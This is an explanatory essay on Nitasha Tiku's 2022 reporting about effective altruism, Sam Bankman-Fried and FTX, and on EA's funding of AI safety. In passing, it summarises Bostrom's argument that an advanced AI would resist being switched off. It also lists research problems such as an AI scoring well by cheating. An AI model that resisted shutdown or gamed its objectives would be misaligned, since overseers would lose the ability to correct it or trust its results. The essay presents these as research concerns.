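# Nitasha Tiku's reporting on effective altruism after the FTX collapse

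## Background: Tiku, effective altruism and the fall of FTX

Nitasha Tiku reported on the culture of Silicon Valley for The Washington Post from 2019 until the paper's layoffs in February 2026. On 17 November 2022, six days after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Post published Tiku's article on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's best-known member and one of its largest donors. Some of his money went to efforts to prevent advanced AI from escaping human control, a cause that many outsiders still regarded as science fiction.

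### Tiku's earlier reporting

At the Post, Tiku covered the people who shape Silicon Valley and those affected by their wealth and power, according to *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs* (Roush, 2026). Tiku had earlier worked at Wired, BuzzFeed News, The Verge and Valleywag, a gossip site about the tech industry. Tiku had written about Mark Zuckerberg's tour of the United States, a church that tried to market religion to software engineers, and what Roush calls the undemocratic nature of tech philanthropy. On the Longform podcast, while still at Wired, Tiku disclaimed the "machismo" of breaking news and said the job's appeal was curiosity.

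In an early piece directly relevant to her later reporting, Tiku profiled the New York followers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI whose members call themselves rationalists, for The New York Observer in July 2012. Tiku wrote that the group's futurism "would seem more at home in a 3D multiplex than a graduate seminar", but that the rationalist label made it harder to dismiss the group as a doomsday cult. Some of the forum's readers took the article for gossip, while others thought it kinder and more accurate than they had expected.

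At the Post, Tiku and Drew Harwell covered AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020. Gebru said the company had fired her after she questioned its commitment to diversity in an email, an account that Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2020) also reported. Google denied firing her. In June 2022, Tiku reported on Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that the company's chatbot system LaMDA had become sentient. Almost all AI researchers rejected that belief, according to *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* (Kahn, 2022).

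### Effective altruism, from mosquito nets to AI

Effective altruism took shape in Oxford in the late 2000s, where the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord built on the work of Peter Singer, a utilitarian who argues that people in rich countries ought to help strangers in poor ones when doing so requires little sacrifice. In the United States, Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities according to how much good they do per dollar. In *Inside effective altruism*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2022, Rebecca Ackermann gives the classic example of the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys and distributes mosquito nets. GiveWell calculated that in 2021 it had directed over $187 million to nets and malaria medication and so saved more than 36,000 lives, at about $5,200 a life. Outsiders have disputed figures of this kind. For example, GiveWell's support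 for deworming rested partly on a 2004 study that other researchers later attacked or failed to replicate.

The same reasoning extends to careers. A banker's salary can pay for far more nets than the banker could hand out in person, so some people may do more good by earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job and donating much of the income. Accounts of EA differ on how the money may be made. According to *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022), some proponents hold that making a lot of money is ethical so long as the goal is to give it away. But MacAskill and 80,000 Hours, the career-advice organisation he co-founded, had advised years earlier that taking a harmful job to donate more is almost always a mistake.

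Longtermism, which came later, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live then. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* brought it to a wide public in the summer of 2022. The case for acting on it rests on expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a trillion people will live if humanity avoids extinction, and that a grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. In expectation, the grant saves a million lives. At GiveWell's price for malaria work, saving that many lives would cost about $5 billion. A donor who accepts both numbers will tend to put existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) well ahead of malaria.

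Both inputs are guesses. Field workers can count bed nets and deaths, but nobody can observe a one-in-a-million change in the odds of extinction, so Ackermann was right that longtermist projects are much harder to hold to account.

Concern about AI entered EA partly from Oxford and partly from California. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom studied threats to humanity's survival and argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals at odds with theirs. Even without malice, a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve that goal once it is off, and a sufficiently capable one might succeed. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Eliezer Yudkowsky had worked on the same problem since the early 2000s at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2009 he launched LessWrong,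 the forum whose New York readers Tiku met three years later. The forum's community overlapped heavily with EA. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% said they had first heard of EA through LessWrong, a share that had dropped to 8.2% by 2020 as the movement found other ways to recruit.

Much of the field of AI safety came from these circles. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, which here mostly meant harm from advanced AI that escapes human control. AI alignment is the part of it that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. AI ethics, Gebru's field, deals with harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and unpaid use of artists' work. The division between the fields was partly about money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the main funder of EA causes, is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari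 Tuna. By late 2022 it had put $260 million into "potential risks from advanced AI", according to MIT Technology Review. MIRI's donors included Peter Thiel's foundation, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Gebru told Ackermann that it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good meant working on artificial general intelligence while people were starving.

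### Bankman-Fried and FTX

Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinking of working for animal welfare, when he met MacAskill in 2012. Over lunch MacAskill made the case for earning to give, and after graduating Bankman-Fried joined Jane Street, a Wall Street trading firm. He left in 2017, worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and then founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm that drew many of its first employees and lenders from EA. In 2019 he started FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money and traded cryptocurrencies.

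By early 2022 Bankman-Fried had an estimated fortune of $24 billion, and he said he would give away 99% of it. FTX promised 1% of its fees to charity. In February 2022 he announced the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grant-maker with MacAskill as an unpaid adviser. The fund's goal was to give up to $1 billion that year, and by June it had made 262 grants and investments in areas from AI to "space governance". Nick Beckstead, who ran the wider FTX Foundation, told the Associated Press in May that about five people worked there and that it was "a bit shoestring", as Beaty and Gamboa recount.

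Bankman-Fried also gave money to politics. His political action committee spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon on a platform of economic growth and pandemic preparedness, and lost the Democratic primary.

FTX came apart in ten days:

- **2 November 2022.** The trade news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet. A large part of the firm's assets consisted of FTT, a token that FTX itself had issued.
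- **6 November.** Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, billions of dollars of which had gone to Alameda.
- **8 November.** FTX halted withdrawals, and Binance agreed in principle to buy it.
- **9 November.** Binance pulled out.
- **10 November.** The Future Fund's team resigned and warned grantees that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.
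- **11 November.** FTX, Alameda and dozens of affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, and Bankman-Fried resigned.

The charities had no endowment to draw on when FTX failed, so the future grants were lost too. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) recalls that Bankman-Fried, asked in October whether he had set up an endowment, told The New York Times that his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing".

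A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026 (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). He had applied for a presidential pardon days before the appeals ruling (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried*), and in September he took his case to the Supreme Court (Slashdot, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction*, citing CNN). Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. In November 2022, no court had yet ruled on the case, so reporters had to describe the misuse of customers' money as alleged.

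### What the press had already written

Ackermann's October article best shows how far criticism of EA had gone while FTX still looked sound. It presents the movement as a small, wealthy and mostly white and male group that had claimed the right to decide what the world needs. Farhad Ebrahimi, who runs a foundation that moves money to communities hit by climate change, found earning to give "very 'benevolent dictator'". Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, came closer to the theme that Tiku would take up. He and Carla Zoe Cremer had circulated a paper in 2021 on the field's narrow range of views. He told Ackermann that a few key funders, knowingly or not, selected for ideas they already liked, so researchers had to "speak that language" to rise and win grants. Kemp is himself a longtermist by some definitions, so his complaint carries more weight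 than a hostile outsider's would. It is still one researcher's account, and the article offers no grant-by-grant evidence for it.

The article also includes the views of the movement's defenders. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, a news site about giving, called EA an "overdue, much-needed counterweight" to the inefficiency of elite philanthropy. The Centre for Effective Altruism had run a contest for criticism of the movement that June, and the Future Fund was offering prizes of up to $1.5 million for critical perspectives on AI. Ackermann asked whether crypto executives might be extracting their wealth from the public, but as a general objection to great fortunes, and nothing in the article suggests that FTX's customers were in danger.

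After the bankruptcy, attention turned first to grantees whose funding was in doubt. An Associated Press story by Beaty and Gamboa, which first ran on 13 November as *FTX bankruptcy also endangers founder's philanthropic gifts* (2022), reported that the investigative newsroom ProPublica had received a third of a $5 million grant for reporting on pandemics and biological threats, and that the rest was on hold. The story also covered the argument about blame that had started inside EA. Moskovitz wrote on Twitter that EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or given him a "convenient rationalization" for it, and that both were bad. MacAskill acknowledged that some of the goodwill towards FTX came from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting. "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed," he wrote. But in the same thread he denied that EA's principles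 had licensed Bankman-Fried's conduct, insisting that the movement had long stressed honesty and ordinary moral limits.

The New York Times put the story on page B1 the next day, under the headline *Collapse of FTX Strikes A Philanthropy Movement* (2022). Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the paper that very young donors with enormous fortunes "gain legitimation from their status as philanthropists", and that everyone around them has an incentive to let them make the decisions as long as the money keeps coming. His point comes close to the argument that charity can shield a donor from scrutiny, though he was speaking about contemporary philanthropy in general. Kahn (2022) wrote in Fortune, also on 14 November, that the collapse had called into question the philosophy behind a whole wave of giving by tech donors. According to Inside Philanthropy's *The Philanthropic Fallout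 from the Collapse of FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022), published on 16 November, damage to the reputation of EA, and of earning to give in particular, might outlast the loss of the money.

That same day Vox published messages in which Bankman-Fried seemed to disown his public ethics. He wrote that he had to be ethical because that is, to some extent, what reputations are made of. He also referred to "this dumb game we woke westerners play", a line Inside Philanthropy later quoted. The messages complicate any attempt to blame EA's doctrines. If he meant them, he may have been using the movement's language without believing much of it, which relates to MacAskill's worry about goodwill.

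Before Tiku's article, the press had already reported the suspicion that EA had given Bankman-Fried credibility, and one of the movement's founders had helped raise it. Coverage since the bankruptcy had hardly discussed the AI side of the story. Beaty and Gamboa do not mention AI, and Ackermann, who had traced the billionaires' funding of AI safety, wrote a month too early to know where some of the money came from.

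## The November 2022 article and its evidence

Tiku published one article on effective altruism in late 2022, "The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny". She argues that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement made people less suspicious of him, and that tech billionaires' money had drawn the movement towards AI. The headline is only about the first argument, although her evidence for the second is better.

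The headline also makes a stronger claim than the text. Saying that a movement "shielded" a man from scrutiny implies that the hard questions never reached him, and perhaps that somebody intended this. Tiku writes only that his closeness to EA "often helped deflect" scrutiny, which allows for other causes and for times when it didn't help. Tiku's weaker claim is the fairer one to test, because editors usually write a newspaper's headlines.

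Tiku argues that people who might have looked into Bankman-Fried's companies looked less hard because EA organisations had praised him and worked with him, and the press had then repeated the picture of a frugal young billionaire who was going to give everything away. She documents the praise and the press's picture of him, but she infers that they reduced scrutiny.

### Praise from EA organisations

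80,000 Hours (2022), MacAskill's career-advice organisation, recorded a long podcast interview with Bankman-Fried in February 2022 and released it that April. The host, Rob Wiblin, introduced him as a long-time vegan who "sleeps on a beanbag at his office" and still lived with roommates. When Wiblin mentioned that some people on Twitter and in the media doubted Bankman-Fried would give his fortune away, he replied that he had given something like $50 million to $100 million so far and that listeners should check again in a year. He said they could also ask people who had known him for a while, including Wiblin. Wiblin himself had no doubts, because he thought Bankman-Fried "couldn't care less" about fast cars or a yacht. When Wiblin asked whether any "fancy expensive things" tempted him, Bankman-Fried said, "I kind of like nice apartments."

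Truthdig's *The Grift Brothers*, a hostile essay from December 2022, put the price of his Bahamas penthouse at $40 million.

Wiblin was not a disinterested interviewer. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex* (Fisher, 2022), Bankman-Fried gave away half his income while he worked at Jane Street, and his biggest donations went to the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. Wiblin also told listeners where to apply for Future Fund grants. On 17 November, the day Tiku's article came out, 80,000 Hours acknowledged in a notice above the transcript that the podcast had held Bankman-Fried up as a positive example, and wrote, "To say the least, we no longer endorse that."

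Another passage of the interview looks worse in hindsight than the one about apartments, and it supports Tiku's argument better than the beanbag does. Wiblin said that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an ordinary person but "not so crazy" from an altruistic point of view. Bankman-Fried completely agreed. The idea was that a second yacht adds little to a rich man's happiness, while a second billion dollars of malaria nets may save nearly as many lives as the first, so a donor should care about the average outcome and not much about the chance of ruin. Both men were talking about Bankman-Fried's own fortune, but he also ran an exchange that held other people's deposits. His willingness to make all-or-nothing bets was a warning sign for those customers, though in the interview it came across as moral seriousness.

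MacAskill's role is also easy to document. In its launch announcement, the FTX Future Fund (2022) listed its team as Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, Leopold Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. MacAskill was only an unpaid adviser, but readers saw a founder of EA among the four people in charge of Bankman-Fried's giving. The announcement also retold the story of how Bankman-Fried had set out at 20 to earn to give.

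### The Sequoia profile

Fisher's profile appeared in September 2022 on the website of Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that had invested in FTX. It gives the most detailed account of how EA helped Bankman-Fried at the start. His first 15 hires at Alameda all came from the movement. When he wanted to borrow $50 million for cryptocurrency trading, Jaan Tallinn, one of MIRI's donors, put up "a good chunk" of it. Half of Alameda's profits went to charities that EA approved of. "This thing couldn't have taken off without EA," said Nishad Singh, FTX's director of engineering. If Singh was right, the movement provided Bankman-Fried with staff and capital well before it improved his reputation.

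The profile also shows that the frugal image persisted despite evidence of luxury. Fisher spent several nights in an FTX apartment with a sunken pool on the balcony and 26-foot glass walls, above a marina full of superyachts. He described this luxury and the beanbag, but still felt that Bankman-Fried was "as selfless as he claims to be". He named "Ethical behavior" as FTX's competitive advantage and said he would rather entrust his money to Bankman-Fried than to the libertarians who ran the rest of the industry.

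Here a writer infers from Sam Bankman-Fried's philosophy of giving that deposits at FTX were safe. Tiku's argument depends on someone having made this inference.

But Fisher was writing for Sequoia, which had invested in FTX and had its own reasons to want customers to trust Bankman-Fried. Vice observed that FTX's backers were eager to promote him as a genius. Hitt recalls in *Back in the Doomsday Spirit* that after the collapse Sequoia deleted the profile and insisted that its partners had run a "rigorous diligence process". The profile is therefore better evidence of how investors used EA in marketing than of how independent reporters came to believe in him. Fisher more or less says so himself when he explains that Bankman-Fried wanted FTX to be the respectable face of crypto, and that the company needed advertising, sponsorship deals and "a charitable wing" to achieve this.

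### Whether people looked less hard

The last step in Tiku's argument, that people asked fewer questions because of EA, is an inference. To prove it, Tiku would have needed a witness who had done so, such as an investor who skipped a check or an editor who dropped a story. The public evidence in November 2022 was mixed.

Fisher explains at some length why Sequoia's partners invested in FTX, but quotes none of them as saying that Bankman-Fried's charity reassured them. Alfred Lin had concluded that people mostly used crypto for trading, so the business to own was an exchange. Michelle Bailhe spent months comparing exchanges and liked FTX because it seemed to want regulators' permission. She also noted that both of Bankman-Fried's parents were lawyers. When Bankman-Fried then described an app in which customers could do anything with their money, including buy a banana, one partner typed "I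 LOVE THIS FOUNDER" into the chat. The partners may have found his charity reassuring anyway, but greed and excitement explain the investment well enough.

Bankman-Fried had plenty of other sources of respectability. Tom Brady and Gisele Bündchen advertised FTX, and Bill Clinton and Tony Blair came to its conference in the Bahamas. He told 80,000 Hours that he probably spent more than half his time on regulation and flew to Washington every couple of weeks. Politicians who met him that often had formed their own view of him, regardless of what they had read about his lifestyle.

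In September 2022 Bloomberg rightly asked whether Sam Bankman-Fried's stake in Alameda created a conflict of interest with FTX, and CoinDesk's report on Alameda's balance sheet set off the collapse. Both outlets knew about his philanthropy and still examined his companies. If EA kept any journalists from looking closely, they were more likely profile writers than reporters who covered crypto markets.

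The evidence from inside the movement is stronger. Grant applicants used the comments under the FTX Future Fund announcement to ask practical questions. An administrator at the University of California, Irvine, wrote that the university had been unable to confirm the FTX Foundation's charitable status, which state tax law required it to do. A colleague at Santa Cruz asked for basic details of the foundation and got downvotes that another user thought were unfair. This is minor evidence, and the questions concerned paperwork rather than solvency, but the downvotes suggest that some readers found routine checks on Bankman-Fried's foundation a nuisance.

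MacAskill came close to conceding part of the argument. In a Twitter thread on 11 November, he wrote that FTX's leaders had more likely than not used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda. He promised to apologise if new information cleared them. If they had deceived people, he didn't know whether his rage at Bankman-Fried or his "self-hatred for falling for this deception" was stronger. He admitted that he used to find worries about the misuse of EA's ideas "speculative and unlikely", and wrote, "I was probably wrong." In these comments and his remark about goodwill that might have laundered fraud, he effectively acknowledged that EA had lent Bankman-Fried credibility and that he had trusted him too much, but they don't show that anyone outside the movement became less vigilant as a result.

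EA members argued over the same point when MacAskill reposted the thread on their forum. Some thought it unfair to expect charity advisers to spot a fraud that professional traders and investors had missed, even though the professionals had billions of dollars to gain from spotting it. Others replied that MacAskill and the Future Fund's staff, unlike most investors, knew Bankman-Fried personally and could judge his character. The second argument is stronger if anyone had given those leaders reason to doubt his character, but evidence about such warnings came out only later.

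### Open Philanthropy's money

For the argument about AI, Tiku turned to the grants of Open Philanthropy, whose money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, not from Bankman-Fried. The totals she reported run from the start of each programme to late 2022:

| Area | Grants | Share of the three large sums |
|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | $728.8 million | 60% |
| Risks from advanced AI | $255.8 million | 21% |
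| Growth of the EA community | $234 million | 19% |
| South Asian air quality | $4.9 million | not included |

The three large sums add up to $1,218.6 million, of which about 21% went to AI. AI's share of all Open Philanthropy's giving was smaller, since the organisation also funded work on farm animals, pandemics and scientific research. The movement's largest funder had spent nearly three times as much on global health as on AI, so the figures don't show that the movement had given up on the poor.

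The $234 million for community growth may be the more surprising number, because a movement famous for counting the cost of each life saved had spent almost as much on its own expansion as on AI. Defenders can reply that a new member who gives away a tenth of their salary for 40 years repays the cost of recruitment many times over. That is a sensible argument for field-building, which means paying for groups, courses, fellowships and events that bring new people into a field. But the return is hard to measure, and the people who judge it belong to the community that gets the money. If many recruits went on to work on AI, the 21% understates how much of the budget served that cause, though the totals don't show how many did.

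Tiku's comparison of funding for AI and air quality is her most striking and least fair, and it makes the priorities look bizarre. AI had received 52 times as much money as efforts to reduce air pollution in South Asia. That pollution kills roughly two million people there each year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Air Quality*.

The air quality programme, however, was less than a year old. Reid (2022), in *Incoming Program Officers for South Asian Air Quality and Global Aid Policy*, announced its first head on 3 January 2022. Open Philanthropy described air quality and aid policy as its first new causes in more than five years, which means that the AI programme had a head start of at least that long. Spread over six years, $255.8 million comes to about $43 million a year, or roughly nine times what air quality got in its first year. That is still a large gap, but it's nowhere near 52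 to 1. (An average is also a rough guide, because grants for AI may have grown over time.)

The comparison also leaves out Open Philanthropy's other health spending. When it advertised for someone to run its air quality programme, it was already spending roughly $100 million a year on direct global health aid, and it presented air quality as a way to expand that work. Its total funding for air quality later passed $30 million. Part of Tiku's point still stands, because Open Philanthropy had been funding AI risk for years before it funded work on air pollution, one of the largest causes of death in the world. A longtermist would answer that the number of deaths doesn't tell a donor how much good the next million dollars will do. That is true, but donors don't know this for AI risk either, because nobody can count the results of that work.

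A month later, Truthdig repeated the $255.8 million figure, describing it as money for "longtermist" causes such as preventing machines from taking over the world. That description is less precise than Tiku's, because longtermists also fund work on pandemics, which Open Philanthropy counted separately.

### How AI came into it

Tiku traces the AI funding to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument that advanced AI might end or ruin humanity's future. In her account, the argument persuaded tech billionaires, and a close network of funders and grantees grew up around it. This history holds up well. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, gives AI safety the same origins and describes EA's influence on it as heavy.

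The same study also describes a stage that tends to be missing from stories about billionaires. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the philosophers' worry into five questions that engineers could work on: how to stop a system from doing damage on the way to its goal, how to stop it from scoring well by cheating, how people can supervise work they have no time to check, how a system can explore without doing harm, and how it can behave sensibly in conditions unlike its training. These are ordinary machine learning problems, and a researcher can care about them without any view on future generations. Donors' money helped the field grow, but that doesn't mean donors' interest was the only thing behind it.

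Bankman-Fried fits Tiku's account. When asked what was urgent, he told Fisher that the arrival of "super-powerful AI" would be one of the moments when people's choices matter most. He was backing Anthropic and Conjecture, two young AI companies concerned with alignment. His FTX Future Fund listed safe AI development among its interests, and its staff told one applicant that they cared more about neglected existential risks such as AI than about economic growth.

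The network was also real, and fairly small. Tallinn backed both MIRI and Alameda, and 80,000 Hours took Bankman-Fried's donations and advertised the fund that MacAskill advised. None of this is improper in itself, and most young research fields have a few patrons who know everybody. The danger is that people who depend on the same money stop contradicting one another. A 2024 ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises, gives this worry some support. After observing the community's forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions, the researchers described close-knit networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone would come to think alike. They did not measure whether this had happened, but they identified the risk using a different method from Tiku's.

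Tiku paraphrases "existential risk", a term that is easy to mistake for extinction alone or for any great disaster. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom defined it to cover both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". This definition includes a dictatorship that everyone survives but that can never fall, but not a plague that kills a billion people if the survivors recover.

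Critics of longtermism mostly dispute the second half of Bostrom's definition, since nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. Somebody has to decide which future counts as "desirable", and Bostrom considers it an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Someone content with a small, peaceful, low-tech civilisation can reasonably object that this builds one group's hopes into a definition that looks neutral.

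### The critics and the missing replies

Carla Zoe Cremer, whom Tiku quoted, had made roughly that objection a year earlier in a paper with Luke Kemp. They argued that the study of existential risk leaned on a "techno-utopian" view of the future which most people don't share, and that a small, unrepresentative group shouldn't settle such questions for everyone. When they released the paper, Cremer wrote that some colleagues had worried about whether it should be published, partly because they feared EA funders would turn against her, Kemp and their institutions. This is testimony from only one side, but it is a fairly specific account of how money could discourage criticism, from someone who worked in the field and had something to lose.

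The other critic in Tiku's article was Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who had become one of the movement's fiercest opponents. Torres knew the literature well, but readers could have predicted the criticism. Cremer is the more useful source for Tiku's argument because she wanted to reform the study of existential risk rather than abolish it.

MacAskill and Bankman-Fried did not respond to the Post, so Tiku used a public thread by MacAskill. The thread fairly represented his view of the alleged fraud and of EA's principles, but he had written it six days earlier, so it could not answer her specific claims. In a reply, he might have explained why he joined the Future Fund or what he had checked first. Bankman-Fried's silence mattered less because his statements had little credibility by then. Someone who knew the grants behind the Open Philanthropy figures could have pointed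 out when the air quality programme began.

Cremer returned to the subject in early 2023 in a Vox essay, "How effective altruists ignored risk", where she borrowed the phrase "Altruism, Inc." from Tiku's article. She criticized the movement's institutions, arguing that people who studied catastrophes for a living had failed to protect their own movement against the risk of relying on a few donors and leaders. She did not blame the philosophy for what Bankman-Fried did. One reader, commenting under Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, noted that she didn't consider longtermism or utilitarianism the main driver. The same reader found many of her concerns legitimate and hoped she would keep talking to the community, despite what the reader called a few "potshots".

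## What later evidence showed, 2023 to 2026

When Tiku's article came out, few people outside the movement knew what EA's leaders had heard about Bankman-Fried before FTX failed. The next day, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* gave a first hint. The details came out in March 2023, when TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* described warnings that began more than four years before the bankruptcy.

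### The warnings

Alameda's EA backers included Tallinn, who lent it cryptocurrency worth $110 million, and Luke Ding, a former currency trader who invested $6 million. By April 2018 its managers wanted Bankman-Fried out. Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism before co-founding Alameda with him, joined other managers in offering to buy him out if he resigned. In a planning document, they accused him of "gross negligence" and of "misreporting numbers", and wrote, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He refused to resign, so the managers left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

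Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky, according to four people who spoke to TIME. At least three people cautioned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. In an email from that period, a senior figure in EA complained that MacAskill had dismissed worries about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness as "rumor".

Nobody told them about a specific crime. Prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, and the people who walked out had left before FTX existed, as one of them pointed out in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*. Some of the complaints sound worse now than they did then. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, recalled that Bankman-Fried kept all the firm's money in "one pool". Firms that trade on their own account, as Alameda did, don't normally separate their capital, though her description now seems to anticipate what happened to FTX's customers.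 The allegation that he misled investors is harder to explain away. It doesn't predict the theft of deposits, but a charity should want to know about it before publicly associating itself with a donor.

MacAskill declined to answer TIME's questions while an investigation was under way. He gave his account in April 2024 in *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024), recalling that people had described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to accept a lower return. He thought Alameda was a foolish venture that was about to fail. When Alameda and FTX made billions instead, he concluded that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured.

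That list contains complaints about competence and risk but none about honesty, which TIME's sources say Mac Aulay had raised with MacAskill. A reader asked about the discrepancy under his post, and he did not reply in the thread. Accounts also differ on how he treated Mac Aulay. Bouscal, who was with her during a phone call with MacAskill in late 2018, said he "basically threatened" her. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), MacAskill said he had since contacted the person concerned. He said that the conversation had been heated but that she didn't think he had meant to intimidate her, and that he remembered it as being about something other than Alameda.

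MacAskill's best evidence is that some of the early critics later advised the Future Fund or took its grants, and others traded on FTX. One forum user objected that this proves little, because staying friendly with Bankman-Fried kept people close to his money. The objection is fair for the grants, but wanting a donor's money can't explain why a former colleague, according to MacAskill, kept most of his life savings on the exchange. At least some of the people who had once thought Bankman-Fried dangerous had sincerely changed their minds.

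In November 2021, a forum user called Jonas V logged a prediction that FTX had a 10% chance per year of losing customers' funds. He expected any loss to come from hacks or bad investments, not fraud. He told one person about several worrying signs, including FTX's purchases of its own token, and later found that the person had forgotten most of them. Jonas V cut his estimate to 5% in March 2022 and lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy.

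Two smaller details in the TIME article matter more to Tiku's argument than the warnings themselves. An early Alameda employee who had seen Bankman-Fried's behaviour said that his standing in EA and closeness to MacAskill discouraged people from speaking out, particularly if they wanted jobs at EA organisations. Someone who did speak out recalled Bankman-Fried boasting that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over his accusers. Tiku's article had lacked such witnesses, although the pressure they described affected colleagues inside the movement, not investors or the press.

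In one documented case, an EA leader also vouched for Bankman-Fried to an outsider. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. "You vouch for him?" Musk asked. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied. This is a clear example of borrowed credibility, although Musk was evidently not too dazzled to ask for a reference.

MacAskill has since accepted this part of the criticism. He had publicly praised Bankman-Fried for driving a Corolla, although he had visited the luxury apartments in the Bahamas and had asked Nishad Singh why the staff lived in such luxury. Singh told him that little else on the island suited them. MacAskill wrote that he now hates that he "at all helped improve" Bankman-Fried's reputation.

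### Two inquiries

Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, hired the law firm Mintz to examine its relationship with FTX. Mintz held dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. In December 2023, Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the organisation knew of the fraud. Halperin (2023), writing for the Mintz team, added that the trial supported this finding, because three of Bankman-Fried's associates had testified that only they and he knew.

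This is good evidence against the most serious suspicion, that EA's leaders were in on the fraud. It hardly bears on Tiku's claim, because a movement can protect someone from scrutiny without knowing what the scrutiny would find. Effective Ventures did not publish the report, citing legal privilege and witness confidentiality. One critic on the EA Forum suggested a better procedure, in which the organisation would have announced a list of questions in advance and committed the investigators to answering each in public. His questions included whether anyone had silenced people with concerns, and whether the charity's vetting of Bankman-Fried as a donor had been negligent by ordinary non-profit standards. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a former board member, conceded that he hadn't thought of this approach.

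In *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the Charity Commission, the British regulator, examined whether the trustees of Effective Ventures' UK arm had protected its assets and managed their conflicts of interest. Two of the trustees, Beckstead and MacAskill, also had roles in FTX's giving, and the Commission found that it was not always clear whom they were acting for. The charity had only started requiring new trustees to disclose potential conflicts in October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed. Still, the Commission found no evidence that either man had acted against the charity's interests, and it praised the trustees for ringfencing the FTX money quickly. Both men resigned from the board during the inquiry.

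These findings support Tiku's case a little. Charities are supposed to check large donors, and the Centre for Effective Altruism had said in February 2021 that an outside firm was researching everyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. But when two trustees also work for the donor's foundation, they are best placed to ask awkward questions about the donor and have a reason not to. The Commission did not conclude that the trustees had avoided asking them.

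### Robinson's defence and Habryka's objection

On 28 March 2024, the day Bankman-Fried was sentenced, the Post published a response from the movement in an opinion piece by Zach Robinson, who had announced the Mintz findings and now ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Robinson argued that Bankman-Fried "doesn’t represent the ideas of effective altruism", and Foulkes (2024), in *Repost*, chose that sentence as the summary for the EA Forum. The headline, "Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who wasn't", went further than the text, as the headline of Tiku's article had. Readers on the forum pointed out that Robinson never denied in the piece that Bankman-Fried had belonged to the movement.

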